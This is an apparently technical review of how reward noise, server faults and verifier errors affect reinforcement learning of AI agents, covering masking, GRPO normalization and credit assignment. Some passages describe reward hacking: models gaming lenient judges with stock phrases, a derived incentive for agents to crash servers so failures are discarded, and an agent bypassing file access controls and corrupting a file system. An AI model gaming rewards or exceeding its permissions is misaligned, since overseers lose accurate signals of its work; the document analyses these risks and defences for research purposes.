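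The spread in scores between runs is about what chance would produce, so it can be explained without assuming that some runs had better servers than others. If a model had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A model in the study that averaged 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A lower figure is expected because real problems differ in difficulty, and the very easy and very hard ones add little variation.

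Most of this variation may also come from the model's own actions rather than its circumstances. In five attempts at each problem, that model solved 52.9% of the problems at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it had mixed results on about 37% of them. When attempts differ because the model chose different actions, training needs the resulting differences in reward. The study doesn't separate this variation from faults in the environment, so its 2.2 to 6.0 points measure how unreliable a single score is, not how often the environment causes the difference.

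### Leaving out attempts that have no verdict

Fixing the servers is the best remedy, but some faults will remain, and the training program needs a rule for the attempts they affect. iCoder's rule has four steps:

1. The verifier compares each error with a closed list of system faults, such as graphics-processor failures, dropped requests and malformed input files. Any error that isn't on the list counts against the agent.
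2. If the error is on the list, the verifier tries again.
3. If it still can't reach a verdict, it records −1 to mean "not judged". Real rewards run from 0 to 1, so the marker can't be mistaken for one.
4. The training program leaves every attempt marked −1 out of its calculations.

The last step matters because iCoder's training compares several attempts at the same task, so one attempt's score affects the advantages of the others. Let mᵢ be 1 if attempt i has a verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of attempts with a verdict. The program calculates

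μ = (1 / N) × Σ mᵢrᵢ

σ² = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ mᵢ(rᵢ − μ)²

Aᵢ = mᵢ × (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward, Aᵢ is the advantage, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Engineers call this masking. The program also divides the total update by the number of judged attempts, and makes no update for a group with fewer than two judged attempts.

Yang and colleagues explain why simpler rules fail. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task. Three succeed, three fail, and the server loses two. The table shows the advantages under four rules, ignoring ε.

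| Rule for the lost attempts | Each success | Each failure | Each lost attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.21 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Keep −1 as a score | +1.05 | −0.15 | −1.35 |
| Give them the group's average | +1.08 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Leave them out | +0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |

Scoring the lost attempts 0 penalizes the agent for the server's faults. Keeping the −1 as a score is worse, because the agent then learns most from those faults and very little from its real failures.

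Giving the lost attempts the group's average score sets their own advantages to zero but inflates the others. The two extra scores at exactly the average lower the group's standard deviation, and the program divides by it, so the other six advantages come out 18% too large. The error grows with the number of faults. If only two of the eight attempts had a verdict, their advantages would be about 2.6 times as large as they should be, so each judged attempt would affect the agent most in the groups with the least evidence.

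Masking also corrects the bias in the earlier example, where two repair methods crashed at different rates. Among attempts with a verdict, the careful method is ten points ahead, so training favors it again. This works only if crashes within each method are as likely to hit good fixes as bad ones. iCoder's strong results don't show how much masking helps in practice, because they come from the whole training recipe.

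*ClawGym II* (2026) similarly discards attempts that hit explicit sandbox failures, such as a failed start or a connection error, and leaves them out of both the advantage calculation and the update. *Belayer* (2026) instead describes a recovery system that saves the attempt by returning the container and the model's text to the same earlier step, where the agent resumes. Restoring only the container would leave the agent with a record of commands that the container had never run. Recovery avoids losing data and the bias that results, but only when the system detects the fault. It wouldn't catch a verifier that reads the wrong setting without raising an error, which was one of the KwaiKAT Team's biggest problems.

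### Deciding who caused the crash

A closed list works well when the agent only submits code and a separate system tests it. It is harder to apply when the agent runs its own commands for dozens of steps, because the agent can then cause nearly every kind of fault that the infrastructure can.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, faced this problem with CANOPY, a training method tested in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. Their agent writes and runs Python programs to carry out tasks in the apps. If it writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory, the attempt scores 0 like any other failure. The training software drops an attempt only if the software running the environment records the fault as the environment's, for example when the system kills a process because another attempt on the same machine used too much memory. These attempts are dropped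 before the group's average is calculated, so they don't distort the other attempts' advantages.

In an appendix, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that this attribution is a rule of thumb and that they know of no way to make it exact for an agent that runs arbitrary code inside the environment. If the software attributes a server fault to the agent, the agent gets an undeserved 0. If it records a crash that the agent caused as a software fault, a real failure is left out of the results, and the agent looks better than it is.

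They also didn't log how many attempts they dropped, and they didn't repeat the training with all dropped attempts scored as failures, which would have put an upper limit on the bias. They report that similar training runs stopped improving at about 47% of tasks solved before they stabilized the environment, and reached 73–74% afterward. They can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer undeserved zeros and how much from fewer lost attempts, but it is as large as the gains from many changes to the algorithm.

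The same team used a much harsher rule when it trained a model to repair software. An attempt that ended in a crash, a timeout or no usable patch scored −0.2, while a patch that failed its tests scored 0. This encourages the agent to avoid crashes, but it can also penalize the agent for crashes it didn't cause.

### When a crash hides a failure

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts, and in half of its failures it also crashes the server. If the training program treats those crashes as server faults and discards the attempts, 85% of the attempts remain. The agent's measured success rate is then 0.70 / 0.85, or 82%, although it is no better at the task.

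This can happen without intent to deceive. An agent that is stuck may try ever larger searches until the memory runs out, so bad attempts crash more often than good ones. Anthropic's strict limit had a similar effect. Most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway, so dropping them would have made the agent look better than it was.

The effect on training could be more serious than the misleading score. Let b be the average reward of the judged attempts at a task, and let q be the chance that the agent will succeed if it continues with its current attempt. Before the division by σ, the expected advantage of continuing is

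q × (1 − b) + (1 − q) × (0 − b) = q − b

A dropped attempt has an advantage of 0. So if the agent can trigger a crash that makes the program drop the attempt, training favors crashing whenever q is less than b. In the example, b is 0.82, so training favors crashing the server over continuing an attempt with a 75% chance of success (q = 0.75). As more failures are dropped, b rises, and training favors crashing attempts with even higher chances of success. If every crash scored 0 instead, b would be 0.70, so continuing the same attempt would have an advantage of +0.05 and crashing −0.70.

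This argument follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested it on a real agent. The agent would also have to encounter a suitable crash by chance before training could reinforce it. But agents can damage the systems they run on. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a report on DeepSeek's system for running agents, describes an agent that tried to bypass file access controls while looking for answers, corrupting the file system and forcing a shutdown. Ordinary commands and mistakes also caused infrastructure failures.

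iCoder's verifier has a partial defense. It accepts a report of a system fault only through a trusted channel, and nothing in the agent's output can trigger that report. An agent can't escape a 0 by printing a fake error message. But an agent with full use of a command line might still cause a real fault, and the trusted channel would report it accurately.

Counting the dropped attempts is an easy safeguard. In the example, if developers know that they dropped 15% of attempts, they can work out that the agent's success rate without crashes would have been between 70% and 85%. The lower figure assumes that all the dropped attempts would have failed, and the higher one that all would have succeeded. With 2% dropped, the range would be 2 points wide. Developers can also check whether the share of dropped attempts rises during training, or is higher on tasks that the agent usually fails.

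### Verifiers that reach the wrong verdict

Masking can't help when the environment works and the verifier gives the wrong answer, because nothing marks the attempt as faulty. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it.

Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct work. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. One audit rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

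Software tests more often err by accepting wrong work, because they catch only the bugs that someone thought to test for. An automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. But when language models wrote tests for repaired code, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the correct patch.

Language models that act as verifiers tend to be lenient as well. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and others have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Egashira and colleagues planted the faults in their experiments, in which models learned to write "Certainly" or fake Python, but agents also find faults that nobody planted. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:"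 because the judge gave credit for them. According to Egashira and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but led to worse results after training because the models being trained learned to exploit them.

Some lenient verifiers do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that naturally occurring gaps in ordinary programming tests raised rewards during training but didn't affect the model's accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs also didn't grow over 800 training steps. A gap is most dangerous when the agent can find it and use it repeatedly. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with a certain opening phrase, the agent can use that phrase to fool it on every task, but there is little to learn from a test suite that misses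 one odd case in one program.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it affects one attempt or a whole group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns. The Qwen3 8B model reached a best score of 0.900 with correct results, 0.891 when they reversed the results for all attempts at a problem together, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of single attempts. They ran the single-attempt version just twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

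Reversing the rewards for a whole group of attempts changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 10% the average signal keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing the reward for a single attempt also changes the group's average and standard deviation, which distorts the advantages of the other attempts. Server faults may follow the same pattern. An outage that gives every attempt in a group a 0 teaches the agent nothing, because there are no differences to learn from, while a crash that hits one good attempt makes that attempt look worse than the others.

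The title of that paper is a little too reassuring. With whole-group error rates of up to 20%, the average loss was less than 1 point, but the confidence interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

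At the same overall error rate, accepting wrong work seems to reduce accuracy more than rejecting correct work. Gupta and Joshi point to two verifiers in Rad and colleagues' experiments, both with a J of 0.3. Accuracy was 16.0% with the verifier that erred mostly by rejecting correct work and 14.6% with the one that erred mostly by accepting wrong work, compared with 20.8% for a perfect verifier.

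Most of this evidence comes from models that write a single answer. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none of the 46 examined how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. The figures for agents come from audits of the tests used to grade them. These audits measure how often a test could go wrong, but not what an agent would learn from it.

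Several repairs take little extra work. One system uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the developers didn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers. Researchers can also check software tests before training by sampling 16 programs per task and looking for wrong ones that pass. In one set of programming problems, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

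## Comparing attempts made under the same conditions

An AI agent's reward depends on how hard the task was, even when the server is reliable and the verifier is accurate. An agent that fails to repair a subtle timing bug may have done better work than one that corrects a misspelled label. One remedy is to compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent gets two tasks equally often, and solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. With a single baseline of 0.5, every success has an advantage of +0.5 and every failure −0.5. With a separate baseline for each task, the advantages are +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure on the easy task, and +0.9 and −0.1 on the hard one. If the agent doesn't choose its tasks, the effect of difficulty cancels out of the average update in both cases, but separate baselines remove much of the noise,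 reducing the average squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.09.

### Group-relative training

A baseline for each task can come from a second model that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this model is typically about as large as the agent itself, and hard to train when the only score comes at the end. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same task several times and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

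Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within an attempt. With 64 answers to each question, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. iCoder uses a version of the same formula that leaves out attempts without a verdict.

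Subtracting the mean removes anything that adds the same amount to every reward in the group. If attempt i earned Cᵢ through its conduct and a shared circumstance added Z, then

(Cᵢ + Z) − (mean of C + Z) = Cᵢ − mean of C

For example, suppose three patches deserve 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, but a strict rater takes 0.3 off each. Their advantages before the division are still +0.2, 0 and −0.2, because the 0.3 cancels when the average score is subtracted. *SAPD* (2026), a paper on training agents from recorded experience, shows that the division only changes the size of the advantages and doesn't contribute to this cancellation. The division would help if the rater had instead halved every score, because it would restore the advantages to their usual size.

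Comparing attempts made under the same conditions doesn't cancel out a circumstance that affects some kinds of conduct more than others. Even on identical servers, the careful repair method from the earlier example would crash more often than the quick one and earn less reward. Comparing only attempts at the same bug removes the reward for picking simple bugs from a list, but the agent also learns nothing about which bugs to choose.

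The attempts in a group must also differ in outcome, because if all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. For G attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update, and even in groups of 64, 17% would give none. Some training programs discard these groups and sample replacements.

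Larger groups help most on hard tasks. Pu and colleagues calculate that if an agent solves a task 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of including both successes and failures, while 32 attempts have an 81% chance. Cutting their groups from 32 attempts to eight lowered the final score by 16.4 points, although it also cut the total number of attempts by three-quarters.

Small groups also have noisier baselines. *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives the example of an attempt with a reward of 0.5, which can be above or below the group's average depending on the other attempts in the group. Training can therefore make the same behavior more likely in one update and less likely in another.

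### Using a peer's result to detect luck

Economists developed the theory of such comparisons for workers. In Bengt Holmström's 1979 model, an employer sees only a result, which depends on the worker's effort and on an outside factor. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) explains that an employer who could observe the outside factor could work out the effort from the result and pay for it directly. Any evidence about the outside factor is therefore useful.

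This is the idea behind the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979. According to the Nobel Prize organization's popular account of the 2016 economics award, pay should depend on all outcomes that could provide information about the worker's actions. Holmström's Nobel lecture slides contrast this with an older accounting rule that pay should depend only on what the worker can control. A manager can't control other companies' share prices, so under the accounting rule they wouldn't affect her pay. But if they fall along with her own company's, the likely cause is the economy rather than her decisions. MIT Sloan's summary of Holmström's work concludes that her pay should depend on how her company's shares do relative to those of similar companies.

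Holmström extended the argument to groups of workers in 1982. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, summarizes the result: a peer's output is valuable insofar as it filters out common shocks. Suppose two salespeople work in the same town. The local economy affects their sales equally, with a variance of 3, and each also has private luck with a variance of 1. The manager judges one of them by her own sales minus w times her colleague's. The noise left in that measure has a variance of

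3(1 − w)² + 1 + w²

The first term is the common luck that remains. The 1 is her own private luck, and w² is the private luck that the comparison adds from her colleague. The best weight is the common variance divided by the sum of the common and private variances, here 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The table also shows what happens when the local economy matters less.

| Measure | Noise if common variance is 3 | Noise if common variance is 0.5 |
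|---|---|---|
| Own sales only | 4 | 1.5 |
| Own sales minus colleague's | 2 | 2 |
| Best weight on colleague's sales | 1.75 (w = 0.75) | 1.33 (w = 0.33) |

When most of the luck is private, subtracting the colleague's full sales makes the measure worse than having no comparison at all.

GRPO always gives the group's average a weight of 1, but it has more peers to average over. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean of G rewards is the same as subtracting the average of the other G − 1 and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G. With seven peers and a common variance of 3, the best weight is about 0.95 and leaves a variance of 1.136. A weight of 1 leaves 1.143, so the simpler rule works almost as well.

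Employers have a financial reason to filter out luck: most workers dislike risk, so a company that makes their pay depend on luck has to pay them more on average. This reason doesn't apply to AI training, because a policy doesn't need compensation for noisy rewards, although the noise still slows training.

Comparison suits AI better than it suits companies in one respect. In GRPO, the same policy makes all the attempts in a group, so no attempt is compared with the work of a more capable agent. Among employees, Yildirim notes, a colleague's good results may be a sign of a strong group of recruits as well as a good market. Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, partly because it penalized talented people in elite groups, though Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such practices since 2022.

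But relative scores don't measure absolute quality, as *CoRPO* (2025) argues. When a reward gives partial credit, the best of eight bad patches gets a positive advantage, so training makes that patch more likely. The same patch would get a negative advantage later, once the agent usually does better.

The theory also doesn't recommend comparison in every case. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) notes that, under the informativeness principle, each worker should be judged alone if a peer's result reveals nothing about that worker's actions. However, the paper finds that a manager who doesn't know all the ways two workers might shirk, and wants to guard against the worst case, does better by paying a bonus when both succeed. This rewards a worker for a colleague's success instead of penalizing it. The gain comes from paying less when both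 shirk, so it has no obvious counterpart in AI training.

### Executives who are paid for luck

Company boards can easily look up how competitors are doing, yet they often fail to consider it when setting executives' pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied changes in company performance that chief executives couldn't control, such as those caused by oil prices. They found that pay rose as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar. One explanation is that executives at poorly governed companies have gained control over how the company sets their pay.

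Later work on energy companies found the same pattern. According to *As Luck Would Have It*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a 10% rise in the oil price raised executive pay by 2%, and pay responded almost as strongly to oil prices as to other changes in a company's market value. The full study, *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?*, found a larger effect at companies with more insiders on the board. Pay also rose more when oil prices went up than it fell when they went down.

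Both findings fit the view that executives influence their own pay, but they don't prove it. According to the study of energy companies, pay for luck can also be reconciled with the theory of efficient contracts. For example, high oil prices might make a good oil executive more valuable to competing companies. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, Holmström spent much of the 1980s and 1990s looking for rational reasons why real contracts are so simple.

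A GRPO program makes the comparison automatically, without relying on a board to choose to do so. But it groups attempts only by task, so it compares them even if their other circumstances differed.

### When attempts in a group meet different conditions

Suppose an agent has to book a flight on a live website. It finds a seat on one attempt, but on an identical attempt an hour later the plane is full. Or the agent may serve simulated customers, some patient and others who give up after two messages. In both cases luck differs between attempts, like the salespeople's private luck, so subtracting the group's average can't remove it.

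Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much luck affects an agent's rewards. Sakib trained a small Qwen model to handle requests in a simulated back office, where it could look up customers, cancel orders and issue refunds. Each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or outdated data. To separate luck from the agent's choices, Sakib ran 16 tasks under eight sets of faults, with eight attempts under each set. The faults alone explained 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards before training, and 44% to 53% afterward.

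Sakib then gave all eight attempts in a group the same faults. This is harder than it sounds, because the attempts soon make different calls in a different order. The simulator therefore ties each fault to an event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order, and not to a position in the sequence. If σ²_env is the variance due to the faults and σ²_pol is the rest, the difference between two attempts' rewards has a variance of

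2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate faults, and 2σ²_pol with shared faults

After training with shared faults, the agent completed 66.8% of test tasks under faulty conditions, compared with 61.8% after training with separate faults. Shared faults gave better results in all three pairs of training runs, but the gap ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points. The experiment also did not show a consistent improvement over the whole course of training, which was the main target Sakib had registered in advance. In a second version, the tools worked but the verifier wrongly failed 10% of successful attempts, and sharing these errors made no clear difference to learning.

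The verifier's errors did create false comparisons. In 56% of the groups where all eight attempts had succeeded, separate errors made at least one look like a failure. Training then penalized the attempts marked as failures and rewarded the rest, although all eight had done equally well. This never happened with shared errors, because the verifier accepted or rejected the whole group.

Sharing conditions within a group also has drawbacks, because a single outage can make every attempt fail. Under tool faults, all attempts received the same reward in 52% to 54% of the groups with shared faults, compared with about 13% of the others. Some of the differences in reward in the other groups were only luck, so it isn't clear how much useful information the agent lost. The agent also sees fewer combinations of faults when they are shared.

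Sharing conditions can make the updates noisier even when it improves the comparisons. Sakib gives an example with two possible actions, where the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Sharing the errors reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9%, but makes the variance of the update 2.2 times as large, because a shared error cancels the whole group's update, while separate errors partly average out across attempts. In the actual agent, sharing reduced the variance of the updates at every stage measured, by 21% to 30% for verifier errors and 40% to 63% for tool faults. Developers can use the method only where they control the randomness, which they can do in a simulator but not on a live website.

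Attempts in the same group can also start under different conditions. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO in traditional reinforcement-learning environments, where each attempt starts from a random position, and found that smaller groups worked better. It suggests this is because the groups mixed different starting positions, so differences in reward may have reflected the position more than the policy.

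### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Researchers mostly agree on subtracting the group's mean, but disagree about dividing by its standard deviation. With pass/fail rewards and k successes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. The table shows the effect of dividing by it in groups of eight.

| Successes among eight | Advantages after subtraction | Advantages after division |
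|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 for the success, −0.125 for each failure | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure |
| 4 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |

Pu and colleagues warn that one lucky success can dominate its group's update. For example, if a weak test accepts a single wrong patch, training strongly reinforces that patch. The subtraction alone gives the lone success seven times the weight of each failure, so the division isn't the main cause. The division changes how much one task counts compared with another, roughly tripling the advantages in the lopsided group but only doubling them in the evenly split one.

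*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. It proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which leaves out the division. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. In tests on mathematics, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers while preserving accuracy. The tests combined both changes, but the shorter answers probably came from no longer dividing by length.

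Bay and Yearick show that when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the group's whole update equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of successful and failed attempts. Without the division, the standard deviation is squared. If that difference is equally large in every group, evenly split groups have the most influence either way. A group with one success in eight has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), argues that the division gives the most weight to tasks that are almost decided and little to those where the agent could learn most. This is true of individual advantages but not of the group's whole update.

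The division also changes what training maximizes. Bay and Yearick explain that, with very large groups, the goal changes from the average success rate p to the average of 2 arcsin √p, so a small improvement in p counts 1 / √(p(1 − p)) times as much. This weight is 2 for a task with a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. In their collection of mathematics problems, the division would raise the share of the total update that goes to tasks with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

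Extra weight on hard tasks may be desirable. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of tasks reached an average success rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Part of that difference may come from larger updates, since the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation gave each task a separate policy consisting of one number, so it couldn't show whether training on one task helps or harms another.

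Another objection is that the advantages are biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in groups with mixed results, GRPO undervalues correct answers on hard tasks and overvalues them on sufficiently easy ones, and that the division doesn't correct this. For a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, a failure in a mixed group of eight has an average advantage of −0.17 before division, when it should be −0.10. But failures in all-failure groups have an advantage of zero, and including them brings the average to −0.0875, seven-eighths of the correct value. Without division, the average update across all groups is therefore smaller than it should be but still in the right direction.

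The division often makes little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. The standard version reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, a gap no larger than the one between repeated runs. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared versions with and without the division on simulated control tasks. Average scores were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in one setting of a pendulum task where the version with the division fell behind. The paper also explains that pass/fail rewards limit the effect, because the standard deviation is at least 0.24 in groups of up to 16 with mixed results, so the division can't inflate any group's advantages very much.

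With finer-grained rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, shows that a lone high score in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47 however small its lead is. (This uses the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give 2.65.) If a rater gives seven patches 0.70 and one patch 0.71, the higher-rated patch gets the same advantage as a lone success among seven failures. If the 0.01 difference is only noise in the rating, the resulting update is large and meaningless.

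One compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which includes many tasks. All tasks in the batch then have the same divisor, so none gets extra weight. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves the guarantee that its training method converges, and that dividing by each group's own standard deviation breaks it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that using the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation made Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters clearly more accurate. If the batch had a standard deviation of 0.3, the patch that scored 0.71 would get an advantage of about 0.03 instead of 2.47.

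## Estimating how much of an outcome the agent's actions caused

A group comparison produces one advantage for a whole attempt, and GRPO applies it to every step. If a coding agent opens the right file, writes a useless test, finds the fault and succeeds, training makes all of these actions more likely, including the useless test. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is called credit assignment. Part of the result may come from chance events during the attempt, and no action should get credit or blame for those.

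Most methods start from the value function V(s), the average reward that the agent will go on to receive from situation s if it keeps following its policy. Let Q(s, a) be the average if it takes action a first and then follows its policy. The advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate this with a lottery. Two people pick different numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. Every set of numbers had the same chance of winning, so the winner's choice has an advantage of zero.

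Now suppose that tickets are free and winning ones pay $100. Red tickets win 1% of the time and blue tickets 2%, so a red ticket is worth $1 on average and a blue one $2. An agent that picks each color half the time has a value of $1.50, so the advantage is −$0.50 for red and +$0.50 for blue. But if the agent picks red and wins, it receives $98.50 more than expected, so the basic update strongly reinforces the worse choice. These errors cancel in the long run, but it takes about 1,200 tickets of each color before the gap between their average payouts reaches twice its standard error.

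### Splitting one result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf extend the idea to long attempts by treating the environment as a second player, called nature. After each of the agent's actions, nature picks what happens next, with fixed probabilities. Nature's moves have advantages too:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − average of V over everything that could have followed action a

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward of any attempt is then exactly

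reward = V(s₀) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The outcome is the sum of the average result from the starting point, the agent's skill, and luck. For the winning red ticket, this is 1.50 − 0.50 + 99 = 100.

The table applies the formula to a coding agent whose server crashes at the end, with invented chances of success.

| Event | Chance of success afterward | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 50% | | |
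| It reads the failing test first | 60% | +10 | |
| A download site is down, so it can't install a debugger | 40% | | −20 |
| It writes a correct fix anyway | 90% | +50 | |
| The server runs out of memory during the final tests | 0% | | −90 |

The reward is 0, but the agent's actions added 60 points to its chances and luck removed 110. GRPO would have made both good actions less likely.

Whether a good outcome counts as skill or luck depends on what the value function treats as fixed. Suppose a bug is in one of two files and the agent guesses correctly. If the values are averages over repeated attempts at that task, the bug is always in the same file, so opening it counts as skill. If they are averages over many tasks that look the same to the agent, the correct guess counts as luck.

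In practice, nobody knows the true chances. Many training programs learn an estimate of V and use the change in V from one step to the next as the advantage. That change equals A + B, so it still contains luck. To separate A from B, Pan and Schölkopf also need to know what else could have happened after each action. They train a neural network on recorded steps to sort the possible next situations into a small number of types and estimate how likely each type is.

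They tested this on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using recorded play from earlier versions of the policy. In games without random events, correcting for luck made no difference, as expected, while correcting for the skill of the recorded actions helped considerably. In games with random events, the agents that corrected for both scored best, followed by those that corrected only for skill, then those that corrected for neither. The method's main weakness is that it has to learn a model of the environment, which takes extra computing and tuning. That model would also be much harder to learn for a language-model agent, whose next situation may be several pages of program output instead of a small game board.

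### Removing rewards that the agent can't affect

Developers may not need to model everything that could happen if they can identify a part of the reward that the agent never influences. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen developed this approach for a mobile-phone network in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their controller set the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band and lost reward for every user with a slow connection. But the number of slow connections depended heavily on how many people were using the network, which the controller couldn't change.

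The method divides the situation into exogenous variables x, which develop in the same way whatever the agent does, and endogenous variables e, which the agent can affect. In symbols, the next x depends only on the current x:

P(x′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x)

The reward also has to be a sum of two parts, R = R_exo(x) + R_end(e, x, a). Dietterich and colleagues prove that the best achievable value then splits in the same way:

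V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

Since V_exo doesn't depend on the policy, any policy optimal for the endogenous reward alone is also optimal for the full reward. Developers can therefore delete the exogenous reward without changing what the agent should learn. The agent still has to observe x, because a busy network may need a different setting from a quiet one.

When developers don't know which variables are exogenous, two algorithms search recorded data for combinations of variables whose next values the agent's actions don't help to predict. A regression then estimates the reward from those variables, and the agent trains on the reward minus that estimate. Psychologists have long recommended similar statistical corrections for output counts.

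The phone-network test used a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Agents trained on the endogenous reward reached their final performance after 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

Removing luck can also slow learning. The variance of the full reward is Var(exo) + Var(end) + 2 Cov(exo, end), so deleting the exogenous part reduces the noise only if

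Var(exo) > −2 Cov(exo, end)

If the exogenous part of the reward and the part the agent influences tend to move in opposite directions, their fluctuations partly cancel, so removing the exogenous part can make the reward noisier. This happens when the variance of the exogenous part is less than -2 times the covariance between the two parts. Dietterich and colleagues built a test in which these values were 0.235 and 0.388. As predicted, an agent given the true split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. Agents that estimated the split from data kept up with the full-reward agent because their algorithms found additional exogenous variation that the researchers hadn't noticed.

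These assumptions are hard to meet with coding agents. A crash changes the reward for a correct patch from 1 to 0 but leaves a wrong patch at 0, so developers can't subtract its effect as a separate amount. Free memory also isn't exogenous if the agent's test runs use it up. The method suits problems such as trading, where market prices mostly change regardless of what one trader does. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) names trading as one of the most prominent applications. It also describes a later version of the method, by Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), that uses causal graphs to define exogenous variables.

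### Using information that arrives later

An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew when it acted, but later events often show how lucky it was. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer with strangers and makes several mistakes. Her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the teams seemed evenly matched, the baseline is the expected result of 0. Alice's advantage is +1, so training reinforces her mistakes. A baseline that included Megan's ability would have been close to +1, leaving an advantage near zero.

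Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), therefore calculates

advantage = Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

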